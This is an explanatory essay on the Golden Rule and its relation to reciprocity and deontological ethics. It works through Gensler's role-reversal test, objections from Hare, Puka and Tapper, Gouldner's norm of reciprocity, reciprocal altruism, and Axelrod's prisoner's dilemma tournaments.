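# The Golden Rule, reciprocity and deontological ethics

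## The Golden Rule, reciprocity and duty defined

The Golden Rule is the moral principle that people should treat others the way they would want to be treated in their place. Most religions and much secular moral thought have some version of it, and many people also call it the ethic of reciprocity. The rule seems to apply even when repayment is impossible, as when a traveller on an empty road finds an injured stranger whom he has never met and will not meet again, and who is too poor and too badly hurt ever to repay help. The second name can therefore mislead, because in everyday speech reciprocity means giving back what one gets.

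Suppose the traveller lives by the instruction "repay others as they treat you". The stranger has done him neither good nor harm and will do nothing for him in return, so the instruction gives him no reason to stop. If he lives instead by "treat others as you want to be treated", he has a reason to stop, because he would want somebody to stop if he were the one in the ditch. That remains true even if he learns that the stranger is penniless. Repayment depends on what the other person did or will do, whereas the Golden Rule depends on what the traveller would want in the other person's place.

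Even indirect repayment gives this traveller little reason to stop. *Idealized versus Real-Life Reciprocity* (Komter, 2014) describes indirect reciprocity, in which one person helps a second, the second helps a third, and the help eventually returns to the first. That might give a traveller in a busy village a reason to stop, but here nobody is watching, and the stranger may never be fit to help anyone.

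### The positive and negative forms

The positive form of the Golden Rule is "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you". The negative form forbids treating others as one would not want to be treated. Jesus gives the positive form in the Gospel of Matthew, and Confucius gives the negative form in the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings. Many writers call the negative form the silver rule, as does the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Golden Rule*. However, *The Golden Rule of Benevolence versus the Silver Rule of Reciprocity* (Tullberg, 2012) uses that name for a different principle, balanced repayment.

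The two forms can differ in what they require of the traveller. If the stranger in the ditch has a purse that the traveller could take unseen, the negative form plainly forbids taking it. Whether it also requires him to stop and help is less clear, and depends on whether walking past someone is a way of treating him. The positive form, on the usual reading, requires the traveller to help.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads even the positive form more narrowly. It treats the rule mainly as a reminder to count other people as one's equals, and separates it from what it calls sibling precepts (loving one's neighbour, turning the other cheek, aiding the afflicted), which all demand more altruism. It argues partly that imagining oneself in another's place gives poor guidance about charity, because many homeless people, it says, would rather be left alone. This argument has some force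 when the other person's wishes are in doubt, but much less when a man is bleeding in a ditch. A reader who accepts the narrower rule may think the traveller should stop out of love of neighbour instead, but that reason does not depend on repayment either.

### How the rule got its second name

It is unclear who first called the rule an ethic of reciprocity, but one likely source of the term is translation. In the *Analects*, a disciple, Zigong, asks for a single word to live by, and Confucius offers *shu*, which he explains as not doing to others what one does not want oneself. James Legge translated *shu* as "RECIPROCITY" in his English version of 1861. Later translations collected by the quotations site WIST differ widely. Jennings kept Legge's word in 1895, although he preferred "like-heartedness". Soothill chose "sympathy" in 1910, Waley "consideration" in 1938 and Slingerland "understanding"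 in 2003, before Watson returned to "reciprocity" in 2007. Lippiello, writing on Confucian ethics, counts *shu* among its most widely debated ideas. The choice of word matters because a considerate person need not expect anything back, and Confucius mentions no return in the passage.

The name "ethic of reciprocity" also spread through interfaith work. Advocates who wanted common ground between religions listed similar maxims from many traditions, as the web essay *Golden Rule introduction* describes. One such advocate is Scarboro Missions, a Canadian Catholic missionary society whose poster of the rule in 13 traditions has hung at the United Nations headquarters since 2002. Its web page *Ethic of Reciprocity* treats the name as equivalent to "Golden Rule" and connects the rule with mutuality and interdependence. The scholars Neusner and Chilton (2008) used a similar phrase in the title of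 their book, *The golden rule: the ethics of reciprocity in world religions*. The name need not imply repayment. New World Encyclopedia's *Golden Rule* uses "the ethic of reciprocity" in the same passage that warns readers not to confuse the rule with revenge or tit for tat.

### Three meanings of reciprocity

Much of the confusion comes from the word itself, which has at least three meanings in this literature.

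The most common kind of reciprocity is exchange, in which people return benefit for benefit and often harm for harm. Komter quotes the sociologist Alvin Gouldner, who described it as "a pattern of mutually contingent exchange of gratifications", meaning that each side gives because the other does. Such transactional reciprocity means treating others well or badly in return for what they did or in expectation of what they will do.

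Reciprocity can be warm. Gouldner saw it as a moral norm as well as a pattern of behaviour, and the anthropologist Marcel Mauss found three obligations in gift-giving: to give, to accept and to give in return. Komter illustrates this warmth with a Dutch study of political refugees whom private households took in during the early 1990s. A Serbian mother and daughter, living in their host's attic, remembered with gratitude that he came up every Friday with flowers and a bottle of wine to eat a dinner they had cooked for him. They could return very little, and it mattered to them that he let them return something. The norm also has a harsh side, as Komter reports that people who cannot give much tend to receive little.

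Reciprocity can also mean role reversal, which is imagining oneself in the other person's position and asking how one wants to be treated there. Nothing has to pass between the two people, so the traveller can do it while the stranger lies unconscious. Lee (2022), in *The Golden Rule, Humanity, and Equality*, argues that the rule presupposes equality between the person acting and the person affected, which made it awkward for Confucius to use in urging rulers to care for their subjects. Lee answers that the rule can still work between unequals because it turns the ruler's attention away from rank and towards the equality of ruler and subject as human beings.

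Philosophers of justice use "reciprocity" in another sense, to mean rules that bind each party equally. For John Rawls, the American political philosopher, the question of reciprocity arises when free people with no moral authority over one another settle the rules of a joint activity and each person's share of its benefits and burdens. According to Komter's account of Rawls, a practice satisfies reciprocity if nobody in it feels exploited or has to give in to claims they do not accept as legitimate. For example, a driver owes it to every other driver to keep to his side of the road, including those who have never made way for him.

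Rawls's theory still includes some exchange. He assumes the parties are roughly equal in power and makes each person's willingness to contribute depend on what the others contribute. Komter notes that critics have called the result "justice as self-interested reciprocity".

These meanings lead to different conclusions about slavery. Komter, following Gouldner, finds exchange even between master and slave, since benefits and burdens still pass between them, though unequally. Rawls holds that slavery is always unjust, so his kind of reciprocity cannot exist there. Role reversal is less conclusive. The Roman philosopher Seneca, in a letter on slaves, advised treating an inferior as one would wish a superior to treat oneself. A master could follow that advice, become much kinder, and still own people. If he imagined himself as the slave without taking the ranks for granted, he would presumably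 want to be free.

### Deontological ethics

Deontological ethics takes its name from the Greek *deon*, meaning duty. Its chief rival is consequentialism, the view that a choice should be judged by its outcomes, so that the right act is the one that does the most good. Deontologists judge choices on other grounds, and most hold that some choices are wrong no matter how much good would come of them.

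The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses a familiar example. A surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. If only the number of lives saved mattered, the surgeon should kill the healthy patient. Nearly everyone recoils from this, and deontologists think that reaction is right. They hold that the surgeon has a duty not to kill, that the patient has a right not to be killed by the surgeon, and that saving five people does not override either.

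Such a duty is a constraint, the term McNaughton and Rawling (2011) use in *Deontological ethics* for moral restrictions that may require someone not to do the most good, and that do not stem from special relationships such as that of parent to child. Constraints need not be absolute. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, but other deontologists would allow someone to violate a constraint if that were the only way to avert a catastrophe.

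Many of these duties rest on the idea that persons have intrinsic worth, which a being has because of what it is, regardless of its use to anyone else. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher and a critic of the Golden Rule, expressed this idea as a ban on treating persons merely as means. The surgeon who kills for organs violates this ban by treating his patient as a store of spare parts. Consequentialists also talk about intrinsic value, but they locate it in states of affairs, such as people being happy, and want as much of it as possible. Deontologists understand a person's worth as a reason to respect that person, not as a quantity to increase. This worth also helps explain why someone whose rights are violated has a complaint of his own, beyond any regret that the world has become a worse place.

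The stranger's purse is a better example for testing claims about duty than the stranger's need for help. The traveller has a duty not to take the purse, whether or not the stranger could ever punish the theft or show gratitude for his restraint. A duty to help is harder to establish, because many deontologists distinguish doing harm from allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts holding a baby's head under water with leaving a baby face down in a puddle. On one view it describes, holding the baby under breaches a categorical duty, but leaving the baby in the puddle does so only if the bystander has some special tie to the child. Theories that start from a right against use by others go further. Failing to help a man is not a way of using him, so on these theories he has no right to help, though there may be other reasons to give it. Two deontologists could therefore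 agree that the traveller ought to stop and help but disagree about whether he owes it to the stranger.

### The argument that reciprocity excludes duties

From the rule's second name some people conclude that it is a rule of exchange, with no room for duties, rights or the intrinsic worth of others. No single text seems to set out all of the reasoning. Reconstructed, it runs as follows:

1. A reciprocity-based system gives people reasons to treat others well only as far as those others return it.
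2. Deontological principles bind whatever the others return.
3. So a reciprocity-based system excludes deontological principles.
4. The Golden Rule is a reciprocity principle.
5. So the Golden Rule excludes deontological principles too.

Different writers hold different parts of this argument. Komter gives some support to the opening premise when she describes reciprocity as a possible "principle of exclusion" for people with little to give. But she is reporting how people behave, and she does not claim that they have no other reasons to treat one another well. She also says that someone who receives a gift feels morally bound to give something in return, so even plain exchange seems to involve a sort of duty.

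The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of deontology implies fairly directly that deontological principles bind people whatever they can expect in return. If good results cannot excuse a wrong act, the prospect of a returned favour cannot either. Past conduct can still create a duty, as when a borrower must repay money because somebody lent it to him. The way philosophers classify theories also counts against the inference that deontology excludes reciprocity. The same encyclopedia lists Rawls among the deontologists, along with David Gauthier, who derived moral rules from what rational bargainers would agree to. It adds that a contract theory need not lead to deontology, but it clearly treats the two as compatible.

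Most of the open disagreement is over whether the Golden Rule is a principle of reciprocity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes nearest to saying that it is, holding that people can follow the rule by keeping to their community's approved norms of reciprocity, without imagining themselves in anyone's place. Yet it also says that the rule requires treating people well when they have mistreated us, and counts this as a weakness. Tullberg denies that the rule is a reciprocity principle. He reads it as advocating generosity even towards people who behave selfishly without restraint, and thinks this makes it destructive in business ethics. Abrahamic Study Hall's *The Golden Rule* (2016), which favours the rule, also separates it from reciprocity. It contrasts the rule with the Latin maxim *do ut des*, "I give so that you will give", though it asserts the contrast more than it argues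 for it.

New World Encyclopedia reports that some philosophers take the Golden Rule, as most religions understand it, to be a virtue of mutual respect and not a deontological principle. They may be right, but the rule could still be compatible with deontological principles, and a respectful person could still have duties.

The argument also needs "reciprocity" to mean the same thing throughout. If it means exchange, the opening premise is plausible, but the Golden Rule is poorly described as reciprocity. If it means role reversal, the description fits, but the opening premise is false, because the traveller has a reason to stop even though the stranger will return nothing. The argument is harder to assess if reciprocity means rules that bind each party equally. Whether such rules give anyone a reason to help the man in the ditch depends on whether he counts as a party when he has nothing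 to contribute, which philosophers who work on justice dispute.

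## The Golden Rule as a test of imagined role reversal

Defenders of the Golden Rule have tried to set out as a procedure the reasoning the traveller follows when he imagines himself in the ditch and asks what he would want there. The fullest attempt is by Harry Gensler, an American philosopher and Jesuit priest whose book *Ethics and the Golden Rule* (2013) answers the main philosophical objections to the rule. He summarises the procedure in four words: know, imagine, test and act. These steps are easier to understand if we divide them a little further and follow one person through them.

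### The steps

Carol is selling her car to Jim for £3,000. She knows that the gearbox will soon fail and that a new one costs £900. Jim has not noticed, and she is thinking of keeping quiet.

She starts by describing what she plans to do. "Selling a used car at an agreed price" is accurate but leaves out what Jim would care about most. A fair description has to include that she knows about the fault and he does not. If she uses the vaguer description, she will get through the later steps easily and learn nothing from them.

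Next she finds out how the act would affect Jim. If he were a mechanic with a spare gearbox in his garage, he might lose an afternoon because of her silence. Suppose instead that he has borrowed the £3,000 and needs the car to get to work.

Then she imagines being in his position, with his debt, his job and his ignorance of the fault. As Michael McCullough explains in his essay *The Golden Rule: Gold or Fool's Gold?*, Gensler means a deliberate effort to think through the consequences for everyone affected, which takes longer than a moment of sympathy. Jeffrey Wattles divides this effort into phases in his essay *A principle of sensitivity and respect*. Someone whose friend has lost a brother first perceives the pain in the friend's face and voice, may then be drawn into experiencing the loss from the friend's position, and finally returns to face the friend as a separate person. Carol must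 also return to her own position, because the decision is hers.

She now asks what she wants a seller to do if she is ever in Jim's position, and finds that she wants the seller to tell her about the fault. Last, she compares that answer with her plan to hide the fault from Jim. She is unwilling for anyone to hide it from her in the same situation.

Gensler's rule forbids this combination. In a short essay reposted by GCGI, a website on ethics and the common good, he words it as "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." The word "only" makes the rule a ban on combining a certain act with a certain attitude, and leaves open which of the two to give up. Carol could tell Jim about the gearbox or call off the sale. In principle she could also become willing for sellers to cheat her, but few people can honestly do that once they have pictured the £900 bill.

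Gensler derives the ban from two more basic kinds of consistency. A conscientious person keeps her actions and attitudes in line with her moral beliefs, and an impartial person judges similar cases alike. Applied to Carol, the argument runs:

1. If Carol is conscientious, she will hide the fault only if she believes that hiding it is all right.
2. If she is impartial, she will believe this only if she also believes that a seller may hide the fault from her in the same situation.
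3. If she is conscientious, she will believe that a seller may do this to her only if she is willing for it to happen.
4. So if she is both conscientious and impartial, she will hide the fault from Jim only if she is willing for a seller to hide it from her in the same situation.

The premise about willingness is the easiest to doubt. A shopkeeper can think it all right for a rival to undercut her prices while wishing he would not. This is presumably why Gensler writes of consent, which is weaker than wanting. The shopkeeper can accept the competition as fair, so she may undercut her rival in turn.

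Tapper, in *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?*, doubts that anyone needs to consult their own wishes in this way. If Carol wants to know what would help Jim, she can look at Jim, and her own case is just one more case. Tapper adds that a selfish person will not begin to care about others by reflecting on how she would like them to treat her. He may well be right on both counts, but Carol already knows that Jim would mind. She may not have noticed that she is excusing herself from a standard she applies to other sellers, and she will not discover this by studying Jim alone.

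### What I would want there and what I want now

The question about wanting is easy to get wrong, because two different questions sound almost the same. Karl sees his three-year-old daughter, Mia, pushing a fork towards an electric socket, and he is about to pull her away. He can truthfully say both of these things:

- If I were in Mia's place, I would want people to leave me alone.
- I now want that, if I were in Mia's place, somebody would pull me away.

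If Karl knew as little about electricity as a toddler does, he would want people to leave him alone. Gensler's test instead uses what the real Karl wants to happen in that imaginary case, which is for somebody to pull him away. Karl can therefore pull Mia away without inconsistency. For the same reason, a judge does not have to free every criminal who would rather go home.

Simkulet (2014), in a hostile review of Gensler's book, discusses a drug addict who asks you to steal pills for her. If you were addicted, you would want the pills. But at present you probably want people to help you break any addiction you develop, so you should help her break hers. Gensler reaches the same conclusion, but Simkulet objects that Gensler's wording does not guarantee it, since anyone in the addict's situation would consent to getting the pills. He proposes adding the word "currently" to the rule.

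The complaint has some merit, because even sympathetic readers misstate the test. McCullough's summary refers to how we would want others to treat us if we had the other person's beliefs and desires, which is close to the question Gensler wanted to exclude.

Relying on the real person's present wish has a drawback, however. A host who disapproves of alcohol may sincerely want people to keep wine from her if she ever comes to like it. She can then refuse wine to a guest who enjoys it and still pass Gensler's test. Bill Puka, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the rule, similarly objects that imagined role reversal in general is done by one person alone, with nobody checking the result, and often ends in deciding what is good for somebody else.

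### Hare and the other person's preferences

The British philosopher R. M. Hare offered a way to give the guest's wish more weight. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that to fully know what another person prefers, we must form an equally strong preference about what should happen to us if we were that person, with that person's preferences. If he is right, a host who fully understands how much her guest would like some wine will now have an equally strong wish to be given wine if she were in the guest's place.

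In Hare's deliberately trivial example, a driver wants to park where someone has left a bicycle, and the cyclist would rather he did not move it. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver's wish has a strength of 5 and the cyclist's a strength of 2. Once the driver has properly imagined being the cyclist, he still wants to park, but he also has a preference of his own, with a strength of 2, that nobody move the bicycle if he were the cyclist. He settles the conflict as he would any other between his own wants, and moves the bicycle. If the cyclist has a bad leg and his wish has a strength of 8, the driver parks elsewhere. Hare arrived at utilitarianism by repeating this exercise for everyone affected.

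The case of the addict is harder for Hare than for Gensler. Someone can fully understand a craving and still prefer that, if he had it himself, nobody would satisfy it. Hare can reply that what counts is what people would prefer if they were prudent, so the addict's later regret weighs against what she wants now. This seems sensible, but it brings back some of the judgement about other people's good that Hare's method had seemed to remove.

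Puka's objection is different and concerns Hare's 1975 article *Abortion and the Golden Rule*. Hare moves from what we wish others to do to us to what we are glad they did, as if changing the tense left the rule the same. Puka replies that wishing and being glad are different attitudes. Mia, for example, does not wish anyone to pull her away from the socket, but in twenty years she may be glad that somebody did. Hare could say that both attitudes express a preference about the same event, but someone applying the rule still has to know which one to go by when they conflict.

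### Wanting rationally

Another approach is to count only rational desires. A. T. Cadoux and Paul Weiss, who wrote about the rule in the first half of the twentieth century, based it on how a person would rationally want others to treat him, which excludes passing or confused wishes. Villarán (2025), in *La regla de oro de la ética*, calls their approach "material" and contrasts it with the "formal" approach of Gensler and Thomas Carson, who rely on consistency.

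Villarán argues that the two approaches are compatible and may complement each other. This is plausible, because a check for consistency has to start from some wishes, and people's wishes can be foolish. But anyone who uses the rule this way must first know which desires are rational. If "rational" just means well informed and free of confusion, some nasty desires may still count as rational. If it means morally decent, a person must already know a good deal about right and wrong before the rule can help.

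### Tastes, masochists and bad wishes

The most common objection to the rule is that people want different things. The Irish playwright George Bernard Shaw joked in *Man and Superman* (1903) that readers should not do to others as they would have others do to them, because "their tastes may not be the same." Gensler gives the example of a host who loves broccoli and serves it to a guest who hates it. In another of his examples, a monkey pulls a fish out of the water because the monkey would not like to be stuck there.

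The best reply is to treat the other person's tastes as part of their situation. The host has to imagine being a guest who hates broccoli, and she will then probably want her host to cook something else. Gensler's essay includes the other person's likes and dislikes in what one has to imagine. Understanding Humanism's *What's wrong with the Golden Rule* makes a similar correction by adding the words "in their situation" to the rule.

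Tapper, who rejects the rule on other grounds, thinks this objection is limited because it would succeed completely only if human beings had no values or tastes in common. He cites Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), who found support in the ethnographic records of 60 societies for a shared morality of cooperation that includes helping kin and respecting prior possession. Such values don't settle matters of taste, such as what to cook for dinner, but they cover many of the cases where a mistake would matter most.

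The host still has to find out what her guest likes, and people who are unsure tend to assume that others resemble themselves. She needs to know only about the broccoli and a few other relevant facts, which she can usually learn by asking. This also answers the extreme form of the worry, which is that nobody can really imagine being somebody else because a person with exactly another's thoughts and reactions would be that other person.

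The masochist is a more awkward case, because if he enjoys pain and follows the rule literally, it seems he should hurt people. McCullough thinks this worry is silly unless we assume that the masochist reasons like a five-year-old, because any adult masochist knows that most people do not share his preference. This reply works for a man who would not want pain if he stopped liking it, but not for one who hates himself so much that he is willing for others to hurt him whether he likes it or not, since he can hurt others and remain consistent.

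Gensler answers that such a man's desires are flawed. According to Tapper's account of the book, Gensler thinks desires can be flawed because they are immoral, psychologically unhealthy or based on false information. The self-hating man should therefore deal with his self-hatred before he uses his wishes as a guide to anything. This view is fairly close to those of Cadoux and Weiss.

A person with immoral wishes may also seem to pass the test. Lena, an accountant, wants her colleague Oskar to help her steal from their clients, and she is willing to help him steal in return. If she considers only Oskar, her conduct is consistent. But the theft also affects the clients, and Lena is surely unwilling to have her own accountant rob her. Most cases like this one fail the test if we consider everyone affected, as Gensler insists we should.

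The role-reversal test does not refute the fanatic. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare considered a Nazi so devoted to his ideal that he is willing for others to kill him if he turns out to be Jewish. Such people must be very rare, but if one exists, his wishes and actions are consistent. Gensler can accept this because he claims only that the rule prescribes consistency, and he denies that all of morality reduces to it. We can still argue with the fanatic about his factual beliefs and how he came to hate Jews.

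Tapper has a less dramatic example that may be more troubling, because nothing is wrong with the person's wishes. Someone who owes $100 asks himself how he would want a debtor to treat him. He cares little for money and would not mind going unpaid, so he concludes that he need not pay. The obvious reply is that he has ignored the creditor's wish for the money. Hare's version would require him to take on that wish at its full strength. On Gensler's version he might still pass the test, if he is willing to go unpaid even in a case where he badly wants the money. But his conclusion would still be wrong, because passing shows only that his act and his attitude are consistent. Tapper also quotes Gensler calling the rule "the summary of morality", which is an overstatement if a man can pass the test and still be wrong to keep the $100.

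### Treating others as they want to be treated

Some people would deal with differing tastes by replacing the Golden Rule with the rule that we should treat others as they want to be treated. Supporters often call this the platinum rule, although some writers use that name for loving one's enemies. ACOFP's *Platinum Rule* (2021), published by an American organisation of family physicians, argues that the Golden Rule implies other people value what we value, and that this is a poor assumption in a diverse country. Scientific American's *Better Patient Care Calls for a 'Platinum Rule'* makes a similar case about medicine. A doctor who would want every possible treatment for herself may press it on a patient who would rather go home, and she can avoid this mistake by asking him what he wants.

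The proposal works well there because the patient is deciding about his own body. It causes problems in other cases. The addict wants pills, and Mia wants to be left alone with the socket. Oskar may want Lena to help him rob the clients. If two sisters both want their late mother's house, nobody can give each of them what she wants. There is also no limit on how much people may want. Gensler calls the mistake of always giving in to others the "doormat fallacy", and says that a person who follows the Golden Rule can refuse a request if he is willing for others to refuse him in similar circumstances. The platinum rule does not allow him to refuse on those grounds.

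Supporters could limit the rule to wishes that are reasonable and harm nobody else. That would help, but they would then need a way to decide which wishes are reasonable. An obvious way is to ask whether one would accept similar wishes from others in one's own case, which is already a form of the Golden Rule.

The platinum rule also may not be a real alternative. Most of us want others to take our tastes into account, so treating others as we want to be treated means taking their tastes into account too. Puka similarly describes treating others as they would wish as a consequence of applying the Golden Rule. The platinum rule is hardest to use when the other person cannot speak. The man in the ditch is unconscious, so unless the traveller knows him, the best he can do is ask what he would want in the man's place.

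### Puka's case against imagination

All these versions assume that following the rule takes imagination. Puka thinks a community's norms can guide people instead, and he bases this on the rule's origins. In his view, it began as modest advice for small, close communities whose members already knew what decent treatment was. If a member needed to picture anything, he could picture the community's elders frowning or beaming at him. On this view, philosophers who turn the rule into a universal principle and then complain that it breaks down are expecting too much of a rule of thumb.

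Puka also thinks that many people are bad at imagining themselves in another's place and simply move their own interests into the other person's situation. He reports that when he explained the difference between empathy and taking another's viewpoint to his classes, many brilliant male students admitted that they did not think they had ever experienced empathy. He prefers to ask people what they want and include them in the decision. McCullough, who is much friendlier to Gensler, also doubts that most of us would go through all the steps in real life.

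Cofnas (2022), in *The Golden Rule: A Naturalistic Perspective*, explains the rule's origins differently. He suggests that moral teachers in several traditions arrived at similar rules because they had noticed that people cooperate better when they use their capacity for empathy to imagine themselves in others' position. He agrees with Puka that the rule often applied only to a limited group, and notes that most rabbinic commentators took the "fellow" whom Leviticus commands people to love to mean a fellow Jew. Neither writer has direct evidence of what the people who first heard the rule thought. Puka infers it from the kind of society they lived in, and Cofnas from general human psychology.

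Imagination may not be the only way to start caring about other people. Schwitzgebel (2025) contrasts it with taking the concern we already have for those close to us and extending it to distant people, and leaves open how well each method works.

Puka's account seems right about much of ordinary life. Most of us do not imagine being the next person in a queue before deciding not to push in. But conventions can be unjust. Puka admits that where a society's ethics are barbaric, following its conventions will not put matters right, though he adds that empathy and skill at taking the other's viewpoint will not either. Yet he says that people can use the rule to judge whether a convention is morally legitimate. To do that, they have to step outside the convention, and a natural way is to imagine being on the receiving end of it.

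Gensler's example is President Kennedy's 1963 appeal for racial equality. Kennedy asked white Americans to imagine being black and hearing that they could not vote, go to the best public schools, eat at most public restaurants or sit at the front of a bus. Segregation was the accepted norm in much of the South, so a white Southerner who followed the Golden Rule only by keeping to local norms would have had no reason to object.

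### Where a return could enter

Puka allows for repayment more readily than Gensler does. He suggests that members of a close-knit group might reasonably add a corollary to the rule, that they owe no consideration to people who take without any thought of giving back. Anderson (2009), in *The Golden Rule: Not So Golden Anymore*, goes further and treats the positive form of the rule itself as a principle of reciprocity, which he defines as "equal give and return".

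The return does not appear anywhere in the procedure, though it should if he is right. Carol describes what she is about to do to Jim and finds out how it will affect him. She imagines being Jim, asks what she now wants a seller to do in that case, and compares her answer with her plan. She never asks what Jim has done for her or what he will do. He may be about to emigrate, and she may never buy another car. The words "as you would have them do unto you" mention others' behavior only as something Carol wishes for. She does not have to predict that they will behave that way or make her honesty depend on it.

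Tapper counts this against the rule. He imagines two neighbours, Flanders, who tries to live by the rule, and Simpson, who takes all the help he can get and gives none. "Nothing in the rule mentions the response of the neighbor," Tapper writes, so Flanders must keep helping, whereas by common sense he could stop.

Flanders may have more freedom to refuse than Tapper allows, because Simpson's past conduct can be part of the situation Flanders has to imagine. Suppose Simpson has borrowed and broken three ladders and now wants a fourth. Flanders can imagine being a man who keeps breaking his neighbour's ladders, and ask whether he is now willing for that neighbour to refuse him another. If he is, he can refuse Simpson without breaking the rule. If he finds that he would want one more chance and would not accept a refusal, he cannot consistently refuse Simpson, even if Simpson has never done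 him a favour.

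## Repayment in kind and where it departs from the Golden Rule

Flanders had to think hard about Simpson's fourth ladder. A neighbour who lived strictly by repayment would find the decision easier, because Simpson has given nothing back and so has no claim to more. Sociologists, biologists and game theorists have studied this simpler rule and worked out fairly precisely when it leads people to treat one another well.

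### Gouldner's norm

Alvin Gouldner gave the best-known sociological account of reciprocity in *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960). He complained that scholars kept calling reciprocity vital to society without saying what they meant by it. His own version requires people to help, and not to injure, those who have helped them. The encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of* credits him as the first to propose that almost all societies endorse some form of this norm. Hénaff (2009) notes that Gouldner thought it as universal as the prohibition of incest.

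The return need only be roughly equal to the gift. If a man mows his neighbour's lawn and she bakes him a cake, neither can be sure whether the cake has settled the debt. Gouldner thought this vagueness useful, because people who may still owe each other something have a reason to stay on good terms. He also thought the norm helps people begin dealing with each other, because they hesitate less to give first when they can expect the other person to feel bound to repay (quoted in Scholte, 2011).

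People can feel strongly indebted even to someone they do not particularly like. In 1971 the psychologist Dennis Regan ran an experiment that his volunteers thought was a study of art appreciation. One participant, Joe, was secretly working for Regan, and at the end Joe asked the others to buy raffle tickets. Normally, the more a volunteer liked Joe, the more likely he was to buy. But if Joe had earlier brought him a soft drink, liking no longer made a significant difference.

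Gouldner knew that his norm gives little guidance on how to treat people who have not helped us and cannot. According to Scholte, he wrote that the norm "cannot apply with full force" to children, old people or people with disabilities. In a later essay he argued that reciprocity alone cannot hold a society together, and that every moral code must also require people to help others because they need it.

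### Favours between animals

Biologists studied repayment to explain how helping could evolve when it puts the helper at a disadvantage. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), Robert Trivers presented a model in which natural selection can work against cheats, animals that accept help and give none. If two animals meet often and the cheat gets no more help after cheating, it can lose more than it gained by not helping. Trivers applied the model to cleaner fish, to the warning cries of birds and to human beings.

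Small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, sometimes from inside the mouth of an animal that could swallow them. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton, in *Evolution of cooperation* (1981), point out that this cleaning occurs on coasts and reefs, where animals keep to fixed home ranges, and seems to be unknown in the open sea. This pattern would be expected if the cooperation depends on the same fish meeting repeatedly.

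"Altruism" here refers only to how behavior helps or harms survival and reproduction. The theory is about how helping evolved, and does not imply that a person who helps a friend secretly wants something in return. We could be genuinely fond of our friends even if that fondness evolved because it tended to help our ancestors survive and reproduce.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study repayment with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ana grows apples and Ben keeps hens. Every Saturday each of them leaves a closed box at a crossroads and takes away the other's. Each can cooperate by filling the box or defect by leaving it empty, and neither knows what the other has done until it is too late to change. Using the points that Axelrod used, a single Saturday can go like this:

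| | Ben leaves a full box | Ben leaves an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana leaves a full box** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 0, Ben 5 |
| **Ana leaves an empty box** | Ana 5, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

If Ben fills his box, Ana gets 5 by cheating and 3 by being honest. If Ben leaves his empty, she gets 1 by cheating and 0 by being honest. So she does better by cheating whatever he does, and the same is true for him. If both reason this way, they both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been honest.

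Leaving aside the possibility that each expects the other to choose alike, neither has a reason to be honest if they meet only once. The same is true if they meet on a fixed number of Saturdays. On the last Saturday neither has anything to lose by cheating, so neither has a reason to be honest on the Saturday before, and so on back to the first. This changes if they do not know which Saturday will be the last.

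### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Axelrod asked game theorists to send him computer programs to play the repeated game, and then had the programs play one another, as he describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each, and two that never did would score 200 each.

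Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with an average of 504 points. It was the simplest program in the contest: it cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did in the round before. The top eight programs never defected first, at least until the last few moves. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

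Axelrod published these results and invited people to try again. He received 62 entries from six countries, and the entrants ranged from professors to a ten-year-old with a home computer. Each round now had a small chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to defect in the final one. Everyone knew that tit for tat had won and anyone could enter it, but only Rapoport did, and he won again.

Tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent in a single game, because it never defects more often than the other player. It won by doing fairly well against almost every opponent. Programs that tried to exploit others gained against the more lenient entries but lost more in long runs of mutual retaliation with the rest.

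These results depend partly on which programs entered. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. When the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, it came twenty-fourth. One of its opponents, Tester, defected in the first round to test its opponent and, if the opponent didn't retaliate, went on to defect every other round. The forgiving program never faced two defections in a row from Tester, so it never retaliated. Axelrod also proved that when future rounds matter enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. But tit for tat's success was more than luck. When Axelrod reran the second tournament with six very different mixtures of programs, tit for tat won five times and came second once.

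### How likely another meeting must be

Suppose Ben plays tit for tat, and let *w* be the chance, after any Saturday, that there will be another. Ana has three plans worth comparing:

- If she always fills her box, she gets 3 every week. Her expected total is 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which comes to 3/(1 − *w*).
- If she never fills it, she gets 5 the first week and 1 every week after that, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).
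- If she alternates, starting with an empty box, Ben's copying keeps him a week behind her. She gets 5, then 0, then 5 again, for a total of 5/(1 − *w*²).

Always filling the box is at least as good as never filling it if 3/(1 − *w*) is at least 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least 1/2. Always filling the box is at least as good as alternating if 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, so *w* must be at least 2/3. Tit for tat therefore removes the gain from both kinds of cheating only if the chance of another round is at least 2/3, which means Ana and Ben trade at least three times on average.

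If the chance is 0.6, honesty earns Ana 7.5 points and constant cheating earns her 6.5, but alternating earns her about 7.8. If it is 0.9, honesty earns her 30, constant cheating 14 and alternating about 26.3, so she should be honest.

Axelrod and Hamilton proved that there is no cleverer plan for Ana. Under tit for tat, Ben responds only to Ana's last move, so whenever she leaves a full box, he is back where he was at the start. If filling the box was her best choice then, it is her best choice every time. If leaving an empty box was best, her next move depends on whether another empty box is better than a full one. If it is, she should keep leaving empty boxes. If not, she should fill the box, which returns her to the start, and so alternate for ever.

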